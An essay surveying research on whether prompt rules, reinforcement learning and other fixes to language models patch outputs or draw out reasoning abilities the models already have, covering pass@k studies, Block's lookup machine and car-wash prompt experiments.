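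Suppose the last few tokens, say c of them, always determine which tokens can validly come next. We can then draw a graph, called a de Bruijn graph, with a point for every possible run of c tokens and an arrow from each point for every valid next token. Every chain of reasoning is a path along the arrows, so a model that has learned all the arrows can follow paths it never saw in training.

There are usually far fewer arrows than paths. Imagine a problem with 30 stages and two options at each stage, where either option can lead to either of the next two. It has only 116 arrows but more than a billion paths. Nadgir and colleagues prove that

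P ≤ E/ε

where E is the number of arrows and P is the expected number of random example paths needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the possible paths. A path is covered if every arrow in it appears in at least one example. To cover 95% of the billion paths, ε is 0.05, so 116/0.05 = 2,320 examples are enough on average.

The theorem describes what the examples contain, and a model might still fail to learn from them. Small transformers did learn in the researchers' tests. One model, trained on about one in every 100 billion paths, could reproduce more than 95% of them. Models also learned paths longer than any they had seen.

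The researchers then fine-tuned a small Qwen model to solve equations. When the training examples included the current equation more often, the model became more accurate with fewer examples, and its correct answers more often came with correct steps. When the examples listed only the operations, the model did no better than one trained to give only the answer.

Writing out every equation made the model more vulnerable to errors in its working. The researchers sometimes replaced the model's next operation with a random one, which a careful solver could undo. With a 30% chance of replacement at each operation, the model that wrote out every equation got 190 answers right, compared with 428 for the model that never did. The first model relied on its written steps, so an error in one line spread to the next. The second model's answers seem to have been largely unaffected by its written steps.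 Nadgir and colleagues recommend writing out the equation at moderate intervals, as a compromise between accuracy and robustness.

In another experiment, they kept the underlying structure of the paths but disguised it by relabelling the tokens differently at different positions. The models then needed many more examples, as if every relabelled arrow were new. The models were learning the structure visible in the text rather than the simpler structure behind it. Shintani's model similarly had trouble with familiar sums when the digits changed position.

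Larger models may use short stretches of context in a similar way. In one experiment, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B could see only the question and the most recent part of their own working, less than a tenth of its average length. They kept at least 90% of their usual accuracy on school mathematics problems, 80% on competition mathematics and 65% on graduate-level science questions. They must therefore have carried most of what they needed forward in the recent text or recovered it from the question.

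A model that learns only which token tends to follow which can end up applying a procedure to new problems, so reasoning and pattern learning don't seem to exclude each other. But the theorem covers new combinations of familiar steps, not steps that never appear in the training data. The improvements from RL also tended to stop where a problem needed steps missing from that data.

### Symbols inside the network

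In October 2026 the Yale linguist Tom McCoy compared how language models grasp symbolic structure to a pointillist painting, which looks like unconnected dots until the viewer steps back. Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026) reports the remark but doesn't name the study, which is probably *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* by McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026).

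A network represents a sentence as a list of numbers, called a vector. If it only added up a vector for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same vector, because the order of addition makes no difference. The network must also record which word is the subject and which is the object.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who is one of McCoy's co-authors, proposed a solution in 1990. Give each word a vector and each role, such as subject or object, another vector. Then multiply every number in the word's vector by every number in its role's vector, which produces a small grid, and add up the grids. Let cats be (1, 0), dogs (0, 1), subject (1, 0) and object (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become:

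| Sentence | Sum of the word vectors | First row of the grid | Second row of the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | (1, 1) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Dogs chase cats | (1, 1) | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The grids differ even though their sums are the same. The numbers inside a real network are much less tidy, so McCoy and colleagues allowed for stretching, rotating and shifting the result. They fitted a formula of this kind to a network's internal vectors, replaced the vectors with the formula's output, and checked whether the network still behaved as before. It mostly did, in small networks trained on lists and in seven language models. They studied one of the seven, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, in detail on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language.

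They could also change a model's behaviour by editing the structure. After they moved "clever" from the subject to the object in the model's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. This is much better evidence than a successful probe, because the edit changed what the model did. The formula also worked for combinations the researchers had left out when fitting it, such as "scientist" as a subject, so the models seem to combine words and roles systematically. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that nothing in a network's design would guarantee this, and McCoy and colleagues agree that nobody built it in, but training produced it.

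A model can have symbolic structure without using it well. For example, it could record exactly which digit is in which column and still add with a collection of rules of thumb. This may also reconcile the study with Studdiford and Lupyan's, since a model can represent that the painting is north of Ali and still choose its answer largely from associations with paintings.

### Block's machine

The best-known objection to judging by answers is a thought experiment in the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one side always responds sensibly, and store the list in a machine. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with it and types the next line. After each new sentence, it finds a stored conversation that matches everything typed so far and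 again types the next line.

The machine responds sensibly to anything anyone types, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because a programmer thought of all its clever remarks in advance. He compares it to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's games are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he can play chess.

Block claims only that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it, and that at least one method, looking up the answer, doesn't qualify. His machine, which works this way, is in effect a collection of patches, one for every possible question. He doesn't require machines to think as humans do, and would call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours.

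Block argues that his machine needs only to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He is answering the objection that the machine couldn't exist. He considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and about 100 sentences in an hour, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Commenting online as NedBlock (2010), he repeated that passing a test of finite length doesn't "entail" intelligence.

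In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) accepts the logical point but thinks it makes no practical difference. He borrows the interactive proof from computer science, in which someone asks questions until the chance of being fooled becomes negligible. He argues that, given very weak assumptions about what is physically possible, a machine that passes a long enough test can't be relying on memorised conversations. His *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) calculates how long a memorising machine could last, and his *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) gives the result as no more than a few seconds.

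Block suggests replacing the full table with a smaller one and a bag of conversational tricks. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argues that this isn't allowed because the table must be exhaustive. A complete table obviously involves no thinking during the conversation, but nobody has shown that a bag of tricks could pass a demanding test, or that one good enough to pass would still be unintelligent.

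A table for all sums of two 100-digit numbers would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, while the carrying machine needs the same 200 rules as before. A system that reliably gets random 100-digit sums right must therefore use a method that works for sums nobody has stored. Language models are in a similar position, because Nadgir and colleagues put the size of pretraining data at about 10¹³ tokens, which is tiny compared with 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahoney, 1999) also draws a formal link between compression and conversation, arguing that compressing text as well as possible is harder than passing Turing's test.

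But compression doesn't force a model to find the right method. Looking one column ahead is also a compact way to add, but it fails on 256+147. Block's table has the correct entry for every case it covers, whereas a compressed method may be wrong on cases nobody has checked.

The replies also concede that the method matters, because, as Block points out, anyone who says that intelligence can't rely on an enormous table has set a condition on what happens inside the machine. The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a related point about evidence in a comment at Daily Nous. A quick look is enough to identify fruit in a grocery store, but it wouldn't be if we knew that people had put a lot of effort into making imitations. Those who defend judging by answers have a stronger case if they say that answers are good evidence of a method than if they say the method is irrelevant.

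### Cases that nobody has tested

The strength of the evidence depends on the tests, which can cover only a limited number of problems. Suppose a model correctly answers 300 problems chosen at random from a large pool. A model that failed on 1% of the pool would do this only about one time in twenty, so the failure rate is probably below 1%. But the model could still fail on every problem of a type that makes up less than 1% of the pool. Someone who worked mainly on that type of problem would find the model useless, despite its perfect score.

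Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) raise this worry about o3 in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* A preview version of o3 had beaten human accuracy on ARC-AGI-1, a well-known set of grid puzzles, and they asked whether models recognise the ideas the puzzles are meant to test. A model that follows one of the unintended rules that Mitchell, one of the researchers, described can solve one puzzle and fail the next.

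A tester who knows how a model reaches its answers can choose which matched pairs to try. Someone who holds that better answers are what matters can welcome this, because it leads to better tests of the answers.

Lean can check proofs, but a doctor or lawyer using a model usually has no such checker and has to decide in advance how far to trust its answers. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that people want the right answer for the right reason so that they can trust these systems, including when no one can check the result. Tal Linzen, who co-wrote the study of symbolic structure, said that a system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

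## The case that fixes release abilities the model already has

A system can have an algorithm and still apply it unreliably. People who know how to add make mistakes in long sums when they are tired, and a pencil and a quiet room help them without teaching them anything. Those who hold a third view think fixes to language models often work the same way, by getting a model to use an ability it already has. Researchers call this elicitation.

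Jo's car wash instruction looks like an example of a fix that released an existing ability. It contained no new facts, so Claude must already have had what it needed to work out the answer. On this view, the sceptics are right that the fix added no reasoning. But the fix was more than a patch, because an ability the instruction released should also work on errands Jo never thought of.

Even a model that answers "drive" because the prompt told it to say "drive" already had the weights to produce that word. The claim that a fix releases an existing ability is therefore only interesting if the model already had a method for solving the problem, not just the capacity to write the answer.

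### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky, in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, how the speaker uses it in practice. English grammar allows the phrase "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". The students recognized a boy, and the boy pointed out a man. Few people can follow this at normal speed. Chomsky's explanation is that they know the rules but run out of memory, because they have to remember each unfinished clause while they process the one inside it.

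This explanation can be tested. If memory is the obstacle, long sentences should be easy as long as no clause interrupts another, and they are. A child can follow "the cat that caught the rat that stole the cheese", and the sentence could go on for much longer.

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), by the psychologist Chaz Firestone, argued that researchers should distinguish what a machine knows from how it performs, as they do with babies. Babies stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, so they seem to know that things fall. They drop their toys anyway, seemingly only because they can't control their hands well.

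Firestone's machine examples come from image recognition. Some programs confidently labelled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. But the programs had to pick from a fixed list of labels that didn't include "meaningless pattern". When Firestone and a colleague gave people the same pictures and a few labels from the list, people chose the same labels as the programs more often than chance.

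Defenders of a model can use this distinction to excuse any failure. They can say that the model had the ability but something got in the way, and if removing that obstacle doesn't help, they can suggest another.

Firestone answers that fair tests can also confirm that an ability is missing. Researchers once taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in case chimpanzees could learn language and lacked only the vocal tract for speech. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Similarly, the image-recognition networks Firestone discusses could not learn to judge whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network did no better than chance after a million. Neither poor visual resolution nor a restricted list of labels could explain this failure, so Firestone concluded that the networks lacked the ability.

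The claim that a model has a hidden ability can be tested if the person making it says in advance what the obstacle is and which failures should disappear without it. The test must also remove the obstacle without supplying part of the solution. GPT-5 reading long numbers in groups of three is a plausible obstacle, because it predicts the pattern in the model's errors. Grouping doesn't explain why Claude Opus 4.1 went wrong mostly in columns that add up to 9 or 10. A shortcut in its method of addition explains those errors better, and that would be a gap in competence.

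Training makes such tests harder to interpret. Many networks labeled a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant". When researchers trained networks on pictures in which texture was no guide, the networks went by shape. Firestone says that the networks could have used shape all along but hadn't needed to. But the new pictures may have taught them to use it, so the result shows that networks of this design can learn to go by shape, not that the original networks could already do so.

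### What RL adds to a base model

The same doubt applies to RL. Venhoff and colleagues stated the elicitation view in the title of a 2025 paper, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. A base model here is the model before RL. If it never solves a problem that the RL version solves, RL has presumably added an ability. But if the base model solves the problem once in a hundred attempts, RL may only have made a rare success common.

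Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Running exactly k attempts would leave too much to luck, so they collect a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of k would include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a problem and 2 are correct. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to choose three of the attempts, and C(8, 3) = 56 of them contain no correct answer. So pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%, while pass@1 is 20%.

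One model can score higher than another when each gets a single attempt per problem, but lower when each gets many. If a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a set, its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@256 is almost 100%. If RL then makes it always solve 60% of the problems and never solve the rest, it will score 60% on both.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on difficult mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others:

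| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning (RL) nearly tripled one model's accuracy on a single attempt but slightly narrowed the range of problems it could solve at all. A Qwen base model was also compared with its RL version on the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The base model solved 23 problems, including all 19 that the RL version solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 19 of the 20 that its RL version solved.

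Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL methods make good solutions more likely without creating new kinds of reasoning. A model trained instead on chains of thought from a stronger model beat its base model at every k they tried. This supports their conclusion because it shows that pass@k can detect abilities added by training.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sets out a possible explanation based on how RL works. A common form of RL compares each attempt's score with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average score is 1/8. The success is 7/8 above average and each failure is 1/8 below, so training moves the model towards the success. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model gets no signal about which attempts to prefer.

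On any one problem, then, this kind of RL can only reinforce what the model already does some of the time. That doesn't quite prove the elicitation view, because practice on easier problems can change what a model tries on harder ones. This is presumably how RL on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers helped models solve puzzles with five.

### Lucky guesses

Pass@k usually counts correct answers, however the model reached them. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random on each attempt would have about a 23% chance of hitting the answer within 256 attempts. It would have about a 64% chance within 1,024, the largest number of attempts Yue and colleagues used for AIME. Models don't guess this blindly, and partial reasoning that narrows the options would raise these chances.

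Yue and colleagues knew about this problem, so they read the chains of thought behind correct answers to questions that a model got right less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 such questions on school mathematics, and for five of six on AIME, excluding one doubtful case.

However, it is hard to judge whether a model's working is sound. One chain that the paper prints as correct answers a question about how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. After two failed attempts, the model finds the right equation. It then adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1924 instead of 2024, and later uses 805 instead of 905. Both numbers are too small by 100, so the errors cancel when the model subtracts one from the other, and it reaches the correct answer, 73, by luck.

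Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with a version of it trained by reinforcement learning (RL). When only the answer counted, the base model caught up as the number of attempts grew. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the RL version stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025, up to 1,024 attempts.

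The gap was much less apparent on two easier sets of problems, which the base model could solve with sound reasoning within a few attempts. RL brought no improvement on a set with many physics questions. Wen and colleagues also relied on a smaller language model to judge the reasoning. This model checked each chain several times, and the researchers read some of the hardest cases themselves, but it could still have rated the RL version more highly because its writing was tidier.

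A theorem offers one explanation of why rewarding right answers should improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 20%. Rewarding right answers then favours sound reasoning on average, even though nobody checks the steps. This is plausible, but it assumes the model already reasons soundly on some attempts. It explains how RL could make sound reasoning more common, which people who think RL releases existing abilities would expect anyway.

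Lucky guesses therefore weaken the inference from pass@k but don't invalidate it. They probably don't explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a series of tests. But one solution in 1,024 attempts is weak evidence of competence, even if the solution is sound. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, random typing would also produce a correct solution eventually. Competence in Chomsky's sense is a system of rules, not a list of things a speaker might happen to say. The evidence would be more convincing if the model solved the problem about as often after someone changed the numbers and the story.

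### Longer and more varied training

Yue and colleagues left open whether more RL would eventually let a model solve problems its base model can't, and some later results suggest that it can. Wen and colleagues cite the AceReason-Nemotron paper, which reported gains that held even when models were allowed up to 1,024 attempts at each problem, particularly in programming.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports on Guru, a pair of models trained with RL on several kinds of task. The Guru models went beyond what their base models could do on zebra puzzles, which involve using clues to work out facts such as who lives in which house. In mathematics, the gains seemed to come mostly from abilities the base models already had. The paper suggests that the base models had probably seen far fewer of these puzzles than mathematics problems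 during pretraining. If so, RL seems mainly to draw out existing abilities in subjects that pretraining has covered, and to teach more in subjects it hasn't.

Results from 2026 are mixed. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. But it already solved them 23.5% of the time on a single attempt, so they weren't at the limit of its ability.

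In another small Qwen model, Du and colleagues found that much of the early improvement came from putting answers in the format the grader required. Accuracy, counting only correctly formatted answers, rose from 5% to 17.5%. They got a similar rise, to 19.2%, by strengthening a few features of the base model's internal activity without training it. This is a modest form of elicitation, since the model often had the right answer but didn't put it in the format the grader required.

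When they trained that model for 2,000 more steps, its accuracy regardless of format rose from 30% to about 41%. They call this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. It may be, but single-attempt accuracy can't show whether the model learned something new or became more consistent at what it could already do.

RL gets no signal from problems on which every attempt fails, and Cai and colleagues tried to get around this. In each of three rounds, they looked for problems that a model solved only after many attempts or not at all. They trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of these and then applied RL. Averaged over five models and three sets of mathematics problems, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points.

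Some individual results differ widely from the average. On one set, a Llama model solved 73.6% of the problems within 256 attempts before training, 55.4% after ordinary RL and 88% after the method with worked solutions. But ordinary RL raised one Qwen model's score on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, a larger gain than the new method produced, so ordinary RL doesn't always keep a model within its old limits. These scores count only final answers, so some correct answers may be guesses, especially for AIME scores in this range.

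It is unclear whether this result supports elicitation. Cai and colleagues say that the worked solutions introduced new patterns of reasoning, which RL then made stable. That would mean the teacher supplied some of the ability. But 20 solutions per round is very little to learn mathematics from, so a proponent of elicitation could argue that they mainly showed the model how to use what it already knew. Pass@k can't distinguish between these explanations, because it measures whether a model can solve a problem in k attempts, not how it does so.

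All of these experiments used fairly small models that anyone can download. OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem in one attempt, but outsiders can't test whether its base model would have solved it given a thousand attempts. The evidence for elicitation is good for short RL on familiar mathematics, but weakens as training gets longer or tasks get less familiar.

### Where the three views part

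People on all sides can agree that a fix raised a model's score but disagree about what will happen next. Their answers to four questions show where they differ.

| Question | Fixes only patch the output | Better answers are what matters | Fixes release existing abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a prompt rule supply the reasoning or trigger it? | It supplies a strategy, and the model fails where that strategy doesn't fit | Either will do if answers to new problems improve | It triggers the reasoning, so a general rule with no hints about the solution should help |
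| Does a harness count as part of the reasoner? | No, and the failure returns without it | Yes, if people will use the model and harness together | No, but it can give the model room to use its own ability |
| Does a training fix reach untreated cases? | Only cases close to the new examples | It has to, or the fix hasn't worked | Yes, as far as the model's existing ability extends |
| Did the internal computation change? | No, or only near the output | It matters only if it affects future answers | Not much, but the model uses existing computations more often or at better moments |

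Sceptics and those who think a fix elicits an existing ability make nearly the same prediction about the model's internal computation, so both can claim support if researchers find that little has changed inside a fixed model. They disagree much more about tasks the fix did not cover. Sceptics, who see the fix as a patch, expect the model to fail again on the next unfamiliar task, while proponents of elicitation expect it to get many such tasks right without further help.

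## Whether prompt rules supply the reasoning or trigger it

Prompt rules are a good way to test these predictions because anyone can add or remove a rule without changing the model. What a correct answer shows depends on how much of the solution the rule contains. "If someone asks about a car wash, say drive" contains the answer. "Remember that the car has to be there" leaves out the answer but includes the fact that determines it. "State what needs to be accomplished" contains neither and could precede almost any request. If a model starts answering correctly when given a rule that general, it must have supplied the relevant fact itself.

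### The car wash problem

Jo's instruction is a general rule. The model must set out the situation, task, action and result before recommending anything, following STAR, a framework that job applicants learn for interviews.

Jo compared STAR with other additions to the prompt, running 20 trials of each combination on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The "role" described the model as an expert adviser. The "facts" were that a user called Sarah was at home with her Honda Civic parked in the driveway. The "background" added details such as a recent road trip that had left the car dirty.

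| Text placed before the question | Correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Role | 0 |
| Role and facts | 6 |
| Role and STAR | 17 |
| Role, STAR and facts | 19 |
| Role, STAR, facts and background | 20 |

The facts helped much less than STAR did, even though knowing where the car is parked seems more useful than a form to fill in. A difference as large as 17 against 6 is unlikely to be luck. The last three rows differ by only one or two trials each, so Jo's estimate that the facts add 10 percentage points to STAR and the background another 5 has little support.

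Jo's explanation of why STAR works follows from how a model produces text. Because the question mentions a short distance and offers a choice between walking and driving, "walk" is a likely answer, and without a rule the model can give it immediately. In about 70% of the wrong answers, the model treated the question as only about distance.

STAR requires the model to write a line about the task before it answers. "Walk" doesn't describe a task, so the model writes down a goal, and the goal in the question is a clean car. In a successful trial it might write "Get your car to the car wash". The question only implied that the car must be there, but the model has now written this down just before choosing, and "walk" no longer fits the preceding text.

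The task line was mainly about the car in all 17 correct answers and about the person in the three wrong ones. This fits Jo's explanation but doesn't prove it, because a model that was already likely to say "drive" may also have been more likely to write about the car. Jo could have tested this by swapping the task lines between trials and letting the model continue from there.

The model evidently knew that a car has to be at the car wash. When Jo replied to wrong answers by asking how the car would get washed if the user walked, the model corrected itself 95% of the time with no system prompt and every time with the role alone. Jo admits that this question gives away most of the solution. But even before that question, roughly one wrong answer in ten mentioned that the car needed to be there and still recommended walking, including one that told the user to drive the car through the wash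 bay on arrival.

This is good evidence that the rule triggered an ability the model already had. A sceptic can fairly reply that the rule supplied a strategy the model hadn't used by itself, which was to state the goal before choosing. Both explanations fit the 20 trials, but they lead to different predictions about what happens when the surroundings or the question change.

### The same rule in a longer prompt

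Jo had become interested in the problem because InterviewMate, an interview-coaching product whose prompt includes STAR, once answered it correctly but later began answering "walk". *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) investigates why, this time with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In the original ten-line prompt, STAR produced the right answer in all 100 trials. In InterviewMate's prompt of more than 60 lines, it did so in none of 20 trials with one job applicant's profile and six of 20 with another's. Jo describes the STAR steps as identical in both prompts, but the longer prompt also included the question "What is the goal or constraint?", which should have made the problem easier.

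The longer prompt told the model to "lead with specifics", and Jo thinks this made it answer before working through STAR. In one separate manual test, the response opened with "Short answer: Walk." It then went through the four steps, noted that the car had to be there, and ended by telling the user to drive. The steps were enough to reach the right answer, but the model had already written the first line.

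If Jo is right, the order matters more than the presence of the rule, which would strengthen the explanation of the first study. But the two prompts differed in many other ways. The longer one told the model to play a candidate in a job interview and to keep most answers between 30 and 60 words. Jo didn't remove these instructions one at a time or move STAR elsewhere, so any of the instructions may have contributed.

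The set of 20 trials with six correct answers also doesn't quite fit the explanation. Only two of the six correct answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, while another five answers mentioned it without clearly recommending driving. Counting correct answers would not reveal either of these results.

Jo also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without a rule, so this study doesn't show how much STAR contributed to the perfect score. Both studies come from one independent researcher, who used a single question and two models from the same company. Jo has withdrawn the suggestion that the first study supported InterviewMate's design, and now thinks the product's original correct answer probably had little to do with STAR.

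The follow-up is a serious warning for anyone who cares about better answers, because the fix failed in the product it was meant for. Those who think rules release an ability can say that having to answer first got in the way. This is at least the kind of specific obstacle Firestone asked for, and Jo named it before running the trials. But a person told to be brief and specific would still say "drive", so whatever the rule releases in Claude is much easier to disturb than the same ability in people.

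### Starting the steps from inside the model

If a prompt rule only triggers an ability, researchers should be able to trigger that ability without the rule. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tried to do this by changing the internal activity of six models with up to 70 billion parameters.

They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at any time. They gave each model 1,000 school mathematics problems twice, once telling it to answer directly without explanation and once telling it to think step by step. Then they looked for the features whose activity differed most between the two instructions just before the model wrote its first token.

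Next, they told the model to answer directly but raised the activity of the features they had found. In the two Llama models, they raised only one feature for one token. The smaller Llama model's accuracy on new problems rose from 24.5% to 73.3%, close to the 79.3% it got with the step-by-step instruction. The larger model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 88.8%, compared with 96.1% with the instruction.

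These models received no text explaining how to solve the problems, so the method must have been in their weights. Part of the improvement, though, came from counteracting the direct instruction, which was not to explain. The models also still wrote out their working. The smaller Llama model's answers grew from an average of 17 tokens to 83, and in one example the most likely first token changed from a symbol or number to "Let", a common way to begin a worked solution. The feature may do little more than start the model writing steps, as the task line does in Jo's explanation, and the steps then lead it to the answer.

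He and colleagues have some evidence that it does more than that. They asked a model to restate a problem using words like "First" and "Therefore" but without calculating anything, and the feature was less active than when the model answered directly. They also suppressed 25 of these features in a small Qwen model while it worked step by step. Its accuracy fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, although its answers were as long as before. This shows that a long answer alone isn't enough to keep accuracy high. It is weaker evidence that the features carry the reasoning, since suppressing 25 features throughout could easily damage other things the model needs.

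Among the step-by-step answers, the feature was no more active in correct ones than in incorrect ones. He et al. therefore describe it as a sign that the model has entered a reasoning mode, not a measure of how well it reasons.

Features found on school mathematics also improved performance on a logic puzzle for most of the models, so they aren't specific to arithmetic. They mostly didn't help on graduate-level science questions, but neither did the step-by-step instruction. I think that result is weak evidence, because many of the step-by-step answers to those questions were nearly the same length, about 510 tokens, which suggests that a length limit cut them off.

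### Problems that a model notices and answers anyway

School mathematics problems contain all the facts the solver needs, but the car wash question is difficult because it leaves out the deciding one. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built SaliTrap, a test made up of 1,145 questions of this kind. Each asks for a plan or a calculation that makes no sense because something about the task is impossible. In one, a shopper wants to pay a supermarket with amusement park tokens and asks how much change to expect. In another, a worker has to carry sand in an open funnel and asks how many trips it will take.

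Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models tested, but it pointed out the problem and declined to go on in only 54.8% of cases. Eight of the models did so in less than 30%. These figures don't show how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues rewrote the items until a model failed on them and kept only the ones that caused a failure. They chose the models for this step from a pool of four, all of which were also among the 12 tested.

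In many of the failures, the model had noticed the problem. GLM-5.1 avoided the trap on 27.1% of the items, and on another 44% it noticed the problem early but did the task anyway. Wu and colleagues report that it complied 86.2% of the time after recognising a trap, but that figure leaves out the cases where it recognised the trap and declined. With those included, it complied on about 62% of the items where it noticed the problem early. Some of these answers may also be reasonable, since a response that warns the shopper that supermarkets don't take tokens and then does the sum counts as a failure.

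Wu and colleagues took the cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem but complied anyway, and asked those models about the impossible fact alone, without the prices and quantities. The models then gave a satisfactory answer at least 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge and that the way the task is presented suppresses it. That is almost certainly true for these cases, but the models had already mentioned the problem in their first answers, and the experiment doesn't cover cases where a model never noticed the problem.

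A second experiment does cover them, because it put a short instruction in front of every item:

| Instruction | GLM-5.1 avoided the trap | DeepSeek V4 Pro avoided the trap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 13.4% |
| Check first whether the tools, materials and conditions make the task possible | 57.4% | 42.5% |
| Give a one-sentence verdict on whether the task is possible, then stop or continue | 43.8% | 32.1% |
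| Warning that the question may contain an impossible premise | 47.8% | 34.7% |

With the first instruction, the share of items on which GLM-5.1 did the task without ever objecting fell from 27.1% to 0.4%. It could spot nearly every trap once it looked for one. But it still avoided only 57.4% of them, so on most of the rest it presumably raised the problem at some point and did the task anyway.

These gains support the view that rules trigger knowledge the model already has, but the rules are less general than STAR. They describe the kind of mistake to look for, without identifying the mistake itself. Every item in SaliTrap also contains an impossibility, so a model that called every task impossible would get a perfect score.

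### Rules that only make a model more cautious

Matched pairs of questions can detect a model that objects to everything. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement and reverses the right answer. For example, someone who wants to wash a car should drive to the car wash, but someone who wants to buy a gift card there can walk.

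They score a model by its selectivity:

selectivity = P(cautious answer when the requirement applies) − P(cautious answer when it doesn't)

The cautious answer is the one that respects the requirement, such as driving. A model that always says "drive" gets every car wash question right but has a selectivity of 1 − 1 = 0. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the cautious answer almost every time the requirement applied, but also 18% of the time when it didn't, for a selectivity of 0.82. The people who checked the questions scored 0.87, but that score is inflated because Li and colleagues used their answers to choose the questions.

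Li and colleagues then tried three general rules on four models, telling them to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal down into the steps or resources it requires. Only one of the 12 combinations of rule and model reliably improved selectivity: telling DeepSeek R1 to break down the goal raised its score by 0.04. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the conditions didn't change its accuracy where the requirement applied, but made it about 5 percentage points more likely to act on a requirement that wasn't there.

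Breaking down the goal is close to what Jo's task line does, so this is the nearest thing to the missing test of that rule on other errands. The result suggests that such a rule does not release a general ability, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the four models already got between 87% and 100% right where the requirement applied, so the rules had little room to help. Second, the questions required the answer on the first line. A model that does no thinking before it starts its reply would have to answer before following the rule, which is the situation Jo blames for the failure inside InterviewMate.

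In another experiment, Li and colleagues tested seven openly available models that had to answer at once. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly each model preferred walking, both to a car wash and to a coffee shop. In every model, distance affected the preference in much the same way for both destinations, although it shouldn't matter for the car wash if a model treats the need for the car as decisive. That need only shifted the preference some way towards driving. Six of the models started to prefer driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, was right at every distance, but mainly because it had little preference for walking even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away.

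So without written steps, these models seem to add up associations, as the sceptics say. This shows how a model can answer correctly simply because it is biased towards driving, but it doesn't settle what the models do when they can write the goal down first.

Recent models still have trouble with errands like the car wash. Li and colleagues tested versions available in July 2026, and GPT-5.4 gave the cautious answer only 47% of the time on errands where something had to be brought along. The ten models answered "drive" 46% of the time on average when asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car. If some of them had learned the car wash answer from Reddit, as Danilevsky suggested, it did little to help them with the tyre question.

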